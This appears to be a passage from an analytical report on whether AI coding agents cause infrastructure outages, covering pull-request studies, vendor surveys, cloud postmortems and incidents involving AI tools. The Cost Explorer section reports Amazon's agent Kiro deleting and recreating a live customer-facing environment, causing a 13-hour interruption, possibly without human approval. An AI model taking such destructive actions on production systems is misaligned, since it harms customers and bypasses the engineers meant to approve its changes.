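For *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected infrastructure changes and then tried to establish who had written them. Their sample was 349,156 pull requests, opened in 49,241 public repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. Each pull request changed files for Terraform, Ansible or one of three similar tools, and more than 80% involved Terraform.

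The researchers call an agent "disclosed" if its own account opened the pull request or the description carries its signature. Many developers have an agent write the change but open the pull request themselves. The researchers found these cases by searching every commit for traces, such as a line that names Claude as co-author. They found 27,842 pull requests from such undisclosed agents and 10,779 from disclosed ones, so a search of accounts and descriptions alone would have missed 72% of these pull requests. AIDev relies mainly on accounts and descriptions, so the first study probably missed many changes by undisclosed agents. Both studies miss agents that leave no trace.

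Before May 2025, agents opened fewer than 100 infrastructure pull requests a month. In May 2026 they opened 8,057, or about 23% of that month's total. Soualhi and Suleiman's sample therefore comes from near the start of this growth. Undisclosed agents account for almost all of the growth since then.

| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Share merged | Difference from people in the same repository |
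|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | |
| Undisclosed agents | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |
| Automation bots | 111,192 | 26 | 51.8% | −29.9 points |

Undisclosed agents have the highest merge rate overall, but within the same repository their pull requests merge less often than people's. Their overall rate is high because developers tend to use them in projects that merge most pull requests anyway. People's own pull requests merge 86.2% of the time in repositories where undisclosed agents are active and 75.6% of the time elsewhere.

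The same problem could affect the gap in human review that Soualhi and Suleiman found. They adjusted for a repository's popularity but did not compare agents and people within each repository. If projects that accept changes from agents also review less in general, part of the gap would be due to the projects rather than the agents.

Merge rates are a poor measure of quality. Projects gave no reason for closing about three quarters of the disclosed agents' unmerged pull requests. Copilot's pull requests were merged 86.6% of the time when a developer submitted them and 70.3% when the agent opened them itself. Developers may have corrected or discarded the agent's weaker work before submitting, or maintainers may have been more suspicious when they could see that an agent had opened the pull request.

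### Similar warning signs, unknown overload risk

Barrak and colleagues also compared the changes themselves, looking for six "sustainability smells", patterns in configuration files that may waste resources. These include oversized machines, a fixed number of servers where it could adjust to demand, logs kept for too long, too many resources declared in one file, and no shared place to store Terraform's record of the infrastructure it manages.

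The study paired each agent pull request that changed Terraform files with the closest one in time by a person in the same repository, no more than 90 days apart. The main comparison covers 2,645 pairs in which both pull requests changed configuration for Amazon's cloud. A program scanned the affected folders before and after each change and counted the new smells. Agents introduced at least one new smell in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people did in 10.3%. The odds ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.25, so the data are compatible with agents being somewhat better or worse than people.

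This is fairly strong evidence that agents are no worse than people at writing such files. The pairs share a repository and a period, so differences between projects can't explain the result. The agents' changes were also larger, which gave them more opportunities for mistakes. The type of task mattered far more than who did it. Among pull requests that created new infrastructure, 39.4% of agents' and 39.8% of people's introduced a smell. Among those that only modified existing settings, the figures were 0.9% and 2.7%. Stricter checks for agents alone would miss about half of the pull requests with new smells.

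The result is less certain for agents working alone, because about 87% of the pairs involve undisclosed agents, whose work a developer submitted and may have corrected. Disclosed agents introduced smells in 15.1% of their pull requests, compared with 13.1% for people, but only 351 pairs involved disclosed agents. Some pull requests in the human group may also have come from agents that left no trace, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

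We can learn little about overload from these results. Missing shared storage for Terraform's record of the infrastructure made up 73% of the smells that agents introduced. This can cause problems when several people change the same infrastructure, but it is not directly related to traffic. The smell most relevant to overload is a fixed number of servers. Only the agent introduced it in five pairs, and only the person did in two. With so few cases, the comparison could miss a large difference in either direction.

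Fixing the smell for oversized machines can even make a stable service vulnerable. In the retry example, the backend could be stable with four attempts only if most of its capacity was normally idle. If an agent replaced the large machines with smaller ones, it would reduce that spare capacity, but the program could record the change as an improvement.

Barrak and colleagues also propose an exploratory scheme for which tasks a team might delegate to agents. It puts changes to existing settings in the group that needs the least extra review. Maintainers accepted undisclosed agents' changes of this type about as often as people's, and few of the agents' changes introduced smells, broadened access rights or threatened stored data. But the scheme has no criterion for load, so changing the retry setting from one to four would fall into this group if Terraform or Ansible managed that setting.

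### What engineering leaders report

In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies. 81% reported at least one incident or outage in the previous six months that they linked to their organization's AI coding tools (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if companies worry about bugs in AI-written code. That interest may have influenced the questions and the choice of respondents, who all worked for likely customers: companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. The figure may not apply to smaller or simpler operations.

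The word "linked" is a bigger problem because it could mean that an agent wrote the faulty line, that an engineer followed bad advice, or that an AI tool misread the logs during an outage that had started for other reasons. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes about 80% of the merged code, almost any incident that began with a code change would be linked to AI. The leaders also may not know the cause in every case, since 93% said in the same survey that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause.

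The 81% is also a share of companies, not incidents. Suppose each company has 20 incidents in six months, and each incident has the same independent chance of being linked to AI. A chance of 8% is then enough for 81% of companies to report at least one AI-linked incident. With 100 incidents per company, 1.6% is enough. The survey result is therefore compatible with AI playing a part in only a small share of incidents.

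Other vendors have published similar figures. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, found that 82% of survey respondents had experienced a production failure linked to AI-generated code in six months, according to IT Brief UK. Qodo, which sells AI code review, commissioned a survey of 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States in March 2026. Of these, 89% reported at least one "AI-related" production incident, but only one in four reported a complete outage directly caused by AI-generated code.

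The lower figure in Qodo's survey comes from a stricter question, which counts only complete outages caused by AI-generated code. Because both conditions changed at once, we can't tell from the survey how much of the drop is due to the word "caused". The agreement between 81% and 82% is also weak confirmation, since both surveys used the same loose term.

### AI use and failed changes

DORA, a Google Cloud research program that studies how well organizations deliver software, surveyed nearly 5,000 people in mid-2025 for its report *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). It asked them what percentage of changes to production degrade the service and then need a fix, such as a rollback. About 36% of respondents answered 8% or less, another 26% answered 8% to 16%, and the rest gave higher figures.

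This question is more useful than Undo's because it relates failures to the number of changes. DORA could also compare people who used AI a lot with people who used it less. According to RedMonk (2025), DORA estimated that of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one with higher AI adoption would report more instability in software delivery, but also greater individual effectiveness and better organizational performance. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarizes the overall pattern as higher throughput, often at the expense of stability. Google Cloud sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this drawback.

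The finding is a correlation between survey answers. Respondents estimated their failure rates, and teams under pressure to deliver quickly may adopt more AI and also cause more failures. The survey also provides little evidence about agents, because 61% of respondents had never used AI in a mode where it works largely unsupervised. By the summer of 2026 agents were far more common, at least in public infrastructure repositories, so the relationship may have changed.

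DORA's latest report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is a guide to estimating costs and benefits that draws on the 2025 research instead of a new survey. It predicts that most organizations will temporarily become less productive and less stable after they adopt AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that the guide's sample calculator raises the share of failed changes from 5% to 6%. That increase is an assumption and should not be cited as a measured effect.

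InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its quality and reliability controls after AI more than doubled the number of changes the company merged each month. If a company doubles its changes and the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%, it has 2.4 times as many failures. Most of this increase comes from the larger number of changes, so a company could have many more outages even if agents' changes failed only slightly more often than engineers' changes.

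Data from companies' own systems don't rely on people's memory, but the results conflict. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that incidents per pull request rose 242.7% in its 2026 data, which would be about 3.4 times as many as before. Faros AI sells tools for measuring engineering teams. Its figure divides all incidents by all pull requests without identifying which change, if any, caused each incident, so an incident that began with a hardware fault could also raise it.

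CircleCI's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), reports more encouraging results in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, which draws on more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. The success rate on main branches had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. But these figures measure whether software builds and passes its tests, so a repository containing the retry change would count as a success.

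### Connecting changes to outages

The repository studies identify individual changes and, with some gaps, their authors, but track the changes only until the merge or shortly before it. The surveys cover incidents without identifying the changes involved. Dividing a figure from one by a figure from the other would not give a failure rate for agents, because the pull requests come mostly from public projects and the incidents from private companies.

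A study linking agents' changes to outages would have to follow each configuration change from its author to its effects on the live service. A large operator could record which changes an agent wrote, which ones an engineer made on an agent's advice, and which ones involved no AI. It would need to get this information from the tools' logs, because commit messages leave out too much. It would also record when each new value reached the machines, including values that agents changed directly, without a pull request.

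The harder part is working out which changes contributed to each incident. Counting only direct triggers, as Prime Video did for its risk model, could miss the retry change. Investigators would need to list every setting that allowed the outage to start, spread or continue, even those that had been live for months. They should make this list without knowing who wrote each change, because people who know that an agent was involved may be quicker to blame it. For the most important cases, they could restore a setting's old value on a test copy of the service, repeat the trigger and see whether the service recovers.

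A fair comparison would also match changes by service, type of setting and period, much as Barrak and colleagues matched pull requests. Engineers may give agents the easier tasks, so the operator could assign some routine changes at random to agents or people, with the same review for both. The comparison should also account for how long each change was live, since a six-month-old setting has had more chances to go through a freeze than one from last week.

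Outages are rare, so comparing how often changes by agents and people contribute to them requires a large sample. If one in 1,000 configuration changes by people contributed to an incident and the true rate for agents were twice as high, a study would need about 23,500 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Counting vulnerable systems would take much less data than counting outages. If the operator knows the traffic and capacity of each backend, researchers could calculate whether each change to retries, timeouts, limits or routing raised the worst-case load above capacity. If 5% of people's changes and 10% of agents' changes did so, about 430 changes from each group would be enough to detect the difference. This would show whether agents create the conditions for overload more often than people do, but not how many outages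 followed, because many vulnerable systems never fail.

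## Postmortems of configuration outages with no reported AI author

In a postmortem, an operator traces an outage back to the change and the conditions that caused it, which the repository studies and surveys do not do. Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and GitHub have published postmortems of five large outages since June 2025. In each outage, a change with no reported AI author got past the operator's checks and then met a condition that the checks had not covered.

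### Crashes on bad input and overloads

Three of the five outages began with a crash on bad input, in which a program reads data it can't handle and stops working. The other two began with an overload, in which servers that could handle any single request receive more than they can process.

| Outage | Change | Hidden condition | First failure | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 12, 2025 | A usage policy with blank fields | Code that couldn't handle a blank field | Bad input | 7 h 27 min |
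| Azure Front Door, October 29, 2025 | A tenant's configuration | Machines couldn't load the result | Bad input | 8 h 20 min |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | Database permissions | A limit of 200 entries in a file | Bad input | 5 h 38 min |
| GitHub, August 17, 2026 | An autoscaling policy | A limit that the policy didn't track | Overload | Almost 8 h |
| Microsoft 365, November 12–13, 2026 | A Windows fix for gateway servers | Heavy load on machines with many processor cores | Overload | 23 h 50 min |

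The retry example is an overload because it does lasting harm only when traffic is high enough. At a tenth of normal traffic, its 60 user requests per second could become at most 240 attempts, and the backend can handle 1,000. Cloudflare's software would still have crashed at a tenth of its traffic, because it failed when it read the oversized file. The Google, Azure and Cloudflare outages are well-known configuration failures, but none closely matches the retry example.

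A validator with the right rule can catch bad input before a merge because the problem is visible in the data itself. It can find a blank field or count the entries in a file without traffic data, but no such rule exists for the retry setting.

The difference between a crash and an overload also matters during the outage. A program that crashed on the new file can run again once engineers restore the old one, but in an overload, waiting requests may keep the servers down even after engineers have undone the change. Most real outages don't fit neatly into one type, though. In all three crash cases, the operators also had to deal with overload, or guard against it, while restoring service.

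### Google Cloud: code that had never run

Google's Service Control checks whether customers are within their quotas, the limits on how much of a service they may use. At about 17:45 UTC on June 12, 2025, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database tables that Service Control reads. The database copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control tried to use the missing data, crashed, restarted, and crashed again on the same policy.

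Google rolled out the faulty code region by region. But the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none arrived during the rollout, according to the part of Google's report that Willison quotes. The rollout therefore didn't test what the code would do when it ran.

Google blamed missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects or regions at a time. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the company said it would have caught the problem in staging, its test environment, if it had used a flag. This seems a little optimistic, because even with a flag, somebody would still have had to test the new code with a policy that contained blank fields.

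According to Google's incident report, engineers found the cause within ten minutes and disabled the faulty code path everywhere within about 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In at least one large region, after the policy crashed Service Control, its many copies restarted at about the same time and overloaded the database that held the policies. This prolonged the outage. The copies did not wait for random, growing intervals before retrying, which BestHub lists among the four main problems in Google's account. Google had to limit the number of restarts, and full recovery in that region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

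The reported length of an outage depends on who measured it. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a record compiled from status updates, gives 7 hours and 27 minutes for the whole incident. GitLab, a software company and Google customer, recorded just under three hours of impact in its *Incident Review* (2025), starting at 17:50 UTC, about five minutes after the policy change.

### Azure Front Door: a check that the change bypassed

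Microsoft and its customers use the Azure Front Door network to deliver websites and applications worldwide. On October 29, 2025, an inadvertent change to the configuration of a tenant (one organization's account on the shared service) triggered a worldwide disruption, according to the Microsoft review quoted by InfoQ (2025). The disruption affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live, the Azure management portal and thousands of customers' websites. *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks from the outside, reports that machines across the global network failed to load properly after the change.

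Microsoft had safeguards that should have rejected the configuration. An early, second-hand summary (Mintlify, 2025) attributes the outage to a defect in the deployment software that let the configuration bypass them. If this is right, a stricter validation rule would not have helped, because the validator never checked the change. This problem is more like the skipped GitHub job that counts as a pass than like the retry change.

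According to Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025), a status message for Microsoft 365 customers, the disruption lasted from 15:45 to 00:05 UTC. Engineers ended it by reloading configurations and spreading traffic across a large number of machines again. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to the university's users, explains that they did this gradually to avoid a new overload while dependent services recovered. As in the routing example with five pools, the first machines to return need some protection from the traffic meant for all the others.

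### Cloudflare: a file that outgrew its limit

The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025 started with a change to the permissions on a database cluster, which Cloudflare made at 11:05 UTC to control access more precisely. Cloudflare (2025) explains in its postmortem that the change let users of the cluster see previously hidden information about some underlying tables. One existing query asked for the columns of a table by the table's name without specifying a database, so it began returning extra rows for the underlying tables.

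Cloudflare used the result of this query to build a file of "features", the traits by which a machine learning model judges whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The file normally contained about 60 features. To save time, the software that read it reserved memory in advance for up to 200, and the new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled.)

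The effect depended on which version of the traffic-handling software a customer used. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots by score turned away many real visitors. A check that detected only crashes would have passed the older version.

Cloudflare was applying the permissions change gradually, to one part of the database cluster after another. But every five minutes the query ran again somewhere on the cluster, and Cloudflare sent the resulting file to its whole network. The file was bad whenever the query ran on a part that already had the new permissions. With a quarter of the cluster updated, for example, roughly one file in four would have been bad. The gradual rollout made bad files less frequent, but each one still went to every machine.

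The fault was harder to diagnose because Cloudflare's network failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal error. Engineers at first suspected an attack, which seemed more likely when Cloudflare's status page, hosted by another company, coincidentally went down at the same time. An automated test had detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but the engineers weren't confident about the cause until around 13:37. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24. By 14:30 they had sent an older file to the whole network and restarted the software, and most traffic was flowing normally again.

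Cloudflare does not list the checks that the permissions change passed, but it says it will now treat configuration files from its own systems with the same caution as user input, which suggests that it had trusted them more. A check that rejected files with more than 200 features would have stopped this one. That limit was in the code of the traffic-handling software, where the person editing the database permissions had no obvious reason to look.

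About ten minutes after the main repair, a second failure started that looks much more like the retry example. Many customers had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, and from 14:40 to 15:30 a backlog of login attempts, together with retries, overwhelmed it even though the bad file was gone. Cloudflare ended this by increasing the number of requests that the system could process at once, so nobody can know whether the dashboard would have cleared the backlog by itself.

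### Microsoft 365: a fault that appeared only under load

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 resembles the earlier retry example. Users reach Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, through a group of gateway servers. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows update built for these servers. The update passed load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

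The update had a defect involving a lock, a mechanism that lets only one task at a time use shared data. When too many tasks competed for the lock, the server ran out of processor time and memory. The competition was worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, which hid the problem. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the test traffic differed from the real traffic.

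Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, lists three conditions that coincided on November 12: reduced capacity from planned maintenance, a shift of Teams traffic onto the Exchange gateways, and peak traffic in North America. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would not have caused a disruption without the defect. Its preliminary report had attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated fault on the previous day, so the explanation changed within a week.

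Almost 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. If the remaining servers shared its traffic equally, each had to carry about 16% more than usual (1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16). They also had to carry the Teams traffic, which a routine automatic process had moved there about 15 hours earlier. When the first servers locked up, the system redirected their traffic to healthy ones, which then locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If all users had kept trying at the normal rate, each remaining server would have faced at least five times its usual load.

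Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses traffic data from many internet providers to show the collapse from the outside. Santiago and Chicago failed first, at about 17:33 UTC, and most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes. Of the 32 locations that went offline, half had lost more than half of their normal traffic by 17:49. Microsoft partitions its network to contain such failures, but the partitions did not stop this one. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could switch to other gateways, but Exchange Online could not.

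Infoblox also measured the retries. Within an hour, responses from Exchange Online had fallen to about 73% below the expected level for the time of day. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above their expected level, as email programs and phones kept trying to connect. At those levels, there were about six times as many attempts per response as usual (1.68 / 0.27 ≈ 6.2). The 68% can't be compared directly with the fourfold traffic in the retry example, because Infoblox counted connections, and one connection can carry many requests.

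The waiting traffic overwhelmed restarted servers, and they locked up again. Infoblox calls this a metastable failure, and there is good evidence for that, since the North American peak, one of the three triggering conditions, ended hours before the outage did. The evidence is incomplete because the restarted servers still had the faulty lock, so the data can't show whether the traffic alone would have kept healthy servers down.

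Microsoft's usual rollback tools were little help because the faulty update was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behavior, and they began installing it at 07:20 UTC on November 13. They updated large groups of servers at a time, in some cases more than half of a region. Operators normally install a risky change on a few servers first, but a few repaired servers would probably have received far more traffic than they could handle. In Infoblox's data, Exchange traffic began to recover at around 11:20 UTC, nearly 18 hours after it had collapsed. According to the summary in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the final report gives the impact an earlier start and a later end, from 16:20 UTC on November 12 to 16:10 UTC the next day.

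Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that on November 13, while still restoring service, Microsoft posted on X that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". The company then attributed the outage to an earlier upgrade of network capacity and a recent network change. Two days later, it published the explanation about the July update. The final report's executive summary is consistent with the denial, since the cause it describes (a latent defect, maintenance, a traffic shift and a busy hour) doesn't require any AI. The denial is reasonable evidence that no agent set off the outage in November, but weaker evidence about how the defect arose, because neither the post nor the explanation establishes whether engineers used a coding tool to write the July update.

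The July change in this outage was to code and reduced the load that a server could survive, whereas the change in the retry example multiplies the traffic without altering the backend's capacity. Both kinds of change can go unnoticed for months.

### GitHub: an autoscaling policy tied to the wrong limit

GitHub's outage of August 17, 2026 is a clearer case of faulty serving configuration. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes the company's explanation. Some of GitHub's programs send their traffic through an Istio proxy, called a sidecar. An autoscaling policy was supposed to add capacity when demand grew, but it tracked only the main program's limits, not the sidecar's.

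When traffic reached a new peak, a sidecar hit its limit on simultaneous requests and the policy did not add capacity correctly. The failure spread to other components. Eventually four load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, ran out of room for connections, and many users could not authenticate.

A schema check would presumably have accepted this policy, because scaling a service according to the load on its main program is sensible. The policy would also have worked as long as the main program reached its limit before the sidecar did. Like the retry setting, it looked reasonable by itself and was wrong only in relation to another component's capacity. Unlike the retry example, which can collapse at an ordinary level of traffic, GitHub's outage began at a record level.

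GitHub published its explanation within about a day, so the sequence of events it gives may be incomplete. Hochstein, who writes regularly about software incidents, would have preferred a preliminary account followed by a more detailed one a couple of weeks later. He notes that the failure is another case of saturation, in which some part of a system reaches its limit, a pattern he has written about many times.

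### How common triggers and retries are

In a 2022 study, Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports from companies of all sizes for typical signs of a metastable failure: a temporary trigger, an effect that multiplied the work or kept the overload going, and certain remedies, such as refusing part of the traffic. They found 22 cases at 11 organizations. At Amazon Web Services, at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade were metastable.

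Engineers' mistakes accounted for about 45% of the triggers. Sudden increases in load contributed to roughly 35% of the cases, and some outages had more than one trigger. Retries were the most common sustaining effect and contributed to more than half of the failures. In over half of the cases, operators recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by dropping requests.

The 45% combines outages caused by faulty configuration, faulty code releases and old bugs that nobody had noticed, so the share set off by configuration changes alone must be lower. Under this classification, the Microsoft 365 defect would count as an engineer's mistake, even though engineers made no change on the day of the outage that would normally have been dangerous.

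The figure for retries may also overstate how common they are in outages generally. The researchers selected cases partly because something had multiplied the work, and retries are the best-known way that happens. Operators who already know about the problem are also more likely to mention retries in a report. With only 22 cases, one case changes any share by between four and five percentage points. The study is strong evidence that retries can turn a brief fault into a long outage at many companies, but it can't show what share of all outages they sustain or how often a change to a retry setting leads to an outage.

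All 22 cases date from 2022 or earlier, before coding agents were in common use, so people and conventional software caused these failures without agents.

### What the outages imply for changes by agents

The permissions change at Cloudflare and the scaling policy at GitHub would have caused the same outages if an agent had written them, because the database and the load balancers react to new values regardless of who chose them. The postmortems are relevant to agents because they describe weaknesses that will also affect agents' changes.

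They also suggest that a list of sensitive settings will be incomplete. A team that required special approval for changes to retries, timeouts, rate limits and routing weights would catch edits that resemble the retry change, but not a permissions change in a database, a blank field in a usage policy or a Windows update. Of the five changes, only GitHub's autoscaling policy is close to what an engineer would put on such a list. At Cloudflare, the author would have done better to ask which programs use the output of the affected queries and what limits those programs have.

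Giving reviewers more information would have helped in some cases more than others. At Cloudflare, a reviewer who could read both the query and the traffic-handling software might have found the limit of 200. Google's reviewers could, in principle, have found the missing error handling in the code. At Microsoft, a reviewer might have spotted the competition for the lock, but only a test on large machines with realistic traffic would have shown how much load the servers could take.

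The postmortems do not show that agents make outages more likely, because they cover a few severe failures and leave out the many harmless changes made by agents or people. The conditions that let a change spread also existed before anyone knew its outcome, so even a severe outage is weak evidence that the change's author was unusually careless.

The absence of a reported AI author isn't evidence in the agents' favor either. If agents write 20% of an operator's changes and their changes are exactly as risky as people's, the chance that five independent outages would all start with a person's change is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This calculation applies only to outages picked without regard to their authors. A set of outages chosen because nobody had reported an AI author will contain no reported AI authors, whatever the true share is.

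"No reported AI author" can also mean that the operator never checked, or checked and didn't report the result. Microsoft addressed the question of AI authorship in one sentence the day after its outage began. A full answer would need authorship records for every change that contributed to the outage, including the July update.

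## Outages in which an AI tool took part

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an outage like the one in the retry example, in which an agent's pull request changes serving configuration, passes its checks and then causes a cascading failure. Companies and engineers have described other outages in which AI tools took part. In several of these, an agent acted directly on a live system or an engineer followed an AI tool's advice, so those cases provide little evidence about harmful changes that pass every check.

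### Five questions for each case

The table compares the cases by whether an agent or another AI tool wrote the change, whether the change went through a pull request, whether it was a change to serving configuration, whether it passed automated checks, and whether the failure cascaded. "Not known" means that the answer isn't clear from the public accounts.

| Case | AI wrote the change? | Pull request? | Serving configuration? | Passed checks? | Cascade? |
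|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sketch.dev, July 2025 | Yes | Not known | No | Not known | Not known |
| Amazon Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Yes, by press accounts | Apparently not | No | Not known | No sign of one |
| Amazon retail site, March 2, 2026 | Company says no | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Amazon retail site, March 5, 2026 | Company says no | Not known | Configuration, kind not known | No, none ran | Not known |
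| Slack application, reported March 2026 | Yes | Not known | No | Not known | Yes, within the application |
| Course website, reported March 2026 | Yes | No | No | Not known | No sign of one |
| NSA network, November 2026 | Not known | Not known | No | Not known | Not known |

No case has a clear yes in more than two columns, and none has one in the pull request column. The March 5 outage is the only one that clearly began with a configuration change, and Amazon's statements imply that AI had no part in it.

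### Cost Explorer: an agent with an engineer's permissions

Four people told the Financial Times that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. Amazon identifies the system as Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they spend on its cloud. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. This is an ordinary way to return a test system to a clean state, but on a live system it leaves customers without service until the rebuild is finished.

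According to the same account, AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions. A second person normally had to approve such changes, but in this case nobody did.

Amazon describes the event as extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. It blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company also told reporters that AI tools were involved only by coincidence and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with them.

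The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources also describe missing controls. Amazon and the sources disagree about which of the two to call the cause. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorization before any action unless a user configures it differently, so either someone approved the deletion or someone had turned the request off. Neither account establishes which. "User error" is a fair description if an engineer read the plan and approved it, but the agent's choice matters much more if nobody saw the plan.

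The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. In a public statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder also reports a narrower denial, that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. A small internal failure would fit both the narrower denial and what the newspaper's sources said.

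### Two outages at Amazon's retail site

Amazon's retail site failed on March 2 and again on March 5, 2026, and some coverage treats the two outages as one. Most of the detail comes from internal documents that Business Insider obtained.

On March 2, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. Citing the Business Insider report, NDTV reports that there were about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's AI tool Q was part of the trigger. The internal review also included a warning about the control plane, which sets up and manages the parts of a system that serve users. According to the review, generative AI would speed up the exposure of "places where guardrails do not exist", and control-plane safety needed investment. Since changes to routing and capacity usually go through a control plane, the warning applies to serving configuration too.

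The outage of March 5 was much larger. Complaints rose sharply at about 2 p.m. New York time as product listings and checkout pages returned errors, according to TTNews' *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers*. The problems lasted six hours and, according to the internal documents, led to 6.3 million lost orders. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon publicly blamed "a software code deployment". But according to the documents, a single authorized operator changed the production configuration without going through the company's formal documentation and approval process, and no automated validation ran before the change went live.

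Amazon therefore lost about 50 times as many orders in the second outage as in the first (6,300,000 / 120,000 = 52.5), and AI involvement was reported only for the first. Two outages are too few to establish a pattern, but if Amazon had tightened its rules only for AI tools after March 2, the larger outage three days later could still have happened.

Amazon disputes much of the coverage. It says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice from an outdated wiki, as described in an earlier section. Amazon doesn't give a date, but the incident was probably the March 2 outage, the only one that the internal documents connect with Q.

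Amazon adds that even in that incident "the cause was unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Engineers call the share of users or systems that a faulty change can affect its blast radius. Wrong advice may well have started the incident, and a large blast radius then made it serious. Amazon counts only the blast radius as the cause, while a postmortem would normally list both.

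*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting where the document was to be discussed. Amazon's denial covers outages from only about one week, so it doesn't contradict the deleted phrase. The deletion doesn't show that the phrase was true, since the first draft may have been wrong. Amazon also laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October and another 16,000 in January, which makes it harder to attribute a rise in incidents over those months to AI.

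### The 90-day reset

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, responded with a 90-day "code safety reset". It covers about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. Two people must review each change to these systems, the engineer must record it in an internal approval tool, and automated checks must confirm that it follows Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and promised longer-term safeguards, some based on fixed rules and some on AI agents.

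Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. This denial is compatible with the reset, because the reported rules depend on which system a change affects and apply whether or not AI was involved. The Financial Times had also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that they don't need this approval, and gave much the same answer to Canadian Occupational Safety for *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

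Sorting changes by system fits the evidence better than sorting them by author. It would have covered the March 5 change, if that change affected a Tier-1 system, and it doesn't require anyone to prove where an idea came from. Requiring the approval tool and automated checks also addresses the gaps the documents describe.

### AI-written code that broke a small service

Smaller operators have less reason to argue about causes, and some publish the faulty code. sketch.dev, a company that makes a coding agent, traced a July 2025 outage to code that a language model had moved from one file to another. While moving it, the model changed a "break" to a "continue" in the error handling. "Break" exits a loop and "continue" starts its next round, so an error that used to end the loop now kept it running forever.

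This case does not involve configuration, but as in the retry example, the edit is tiny and does nothing until an error occurs. Moved code is also hard to review, because a pull request normally shows it as one block deleted and another added, and a reader who assumes the two are identical will miss the word that differs.

Doubrovkine, who maintains an application for the messaging service Slack, used AI to write a job that closes old group conversations (Doubrovkine, 2026). The job sent Slack a separate request to close each conversation, one after another. Slack accepts only one such request per second, so the job hit the limit immediately in a workspace with hundreds of old conversations. According to Doubrovkine, the limit applied across all types of request, so the application could no longer post messages or look up users either.

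Doubrovkine asked the AI to fix the problem, and he calls the resulting version "catastrophically worse". Whenever Slack refused a request, the new program waited for as long as Slack specified, or 60 seconds if Slack gave no time, and then tried again, with no limit on the number of attempts. This would be reasonable for a single request, and a test in which a mock refuses once and then accepts would probably pass. But the application used a library that lets many tasks take turns, and the ordinary command for waiting stopped all of them, so the whole application froze while the cleanup job waited.

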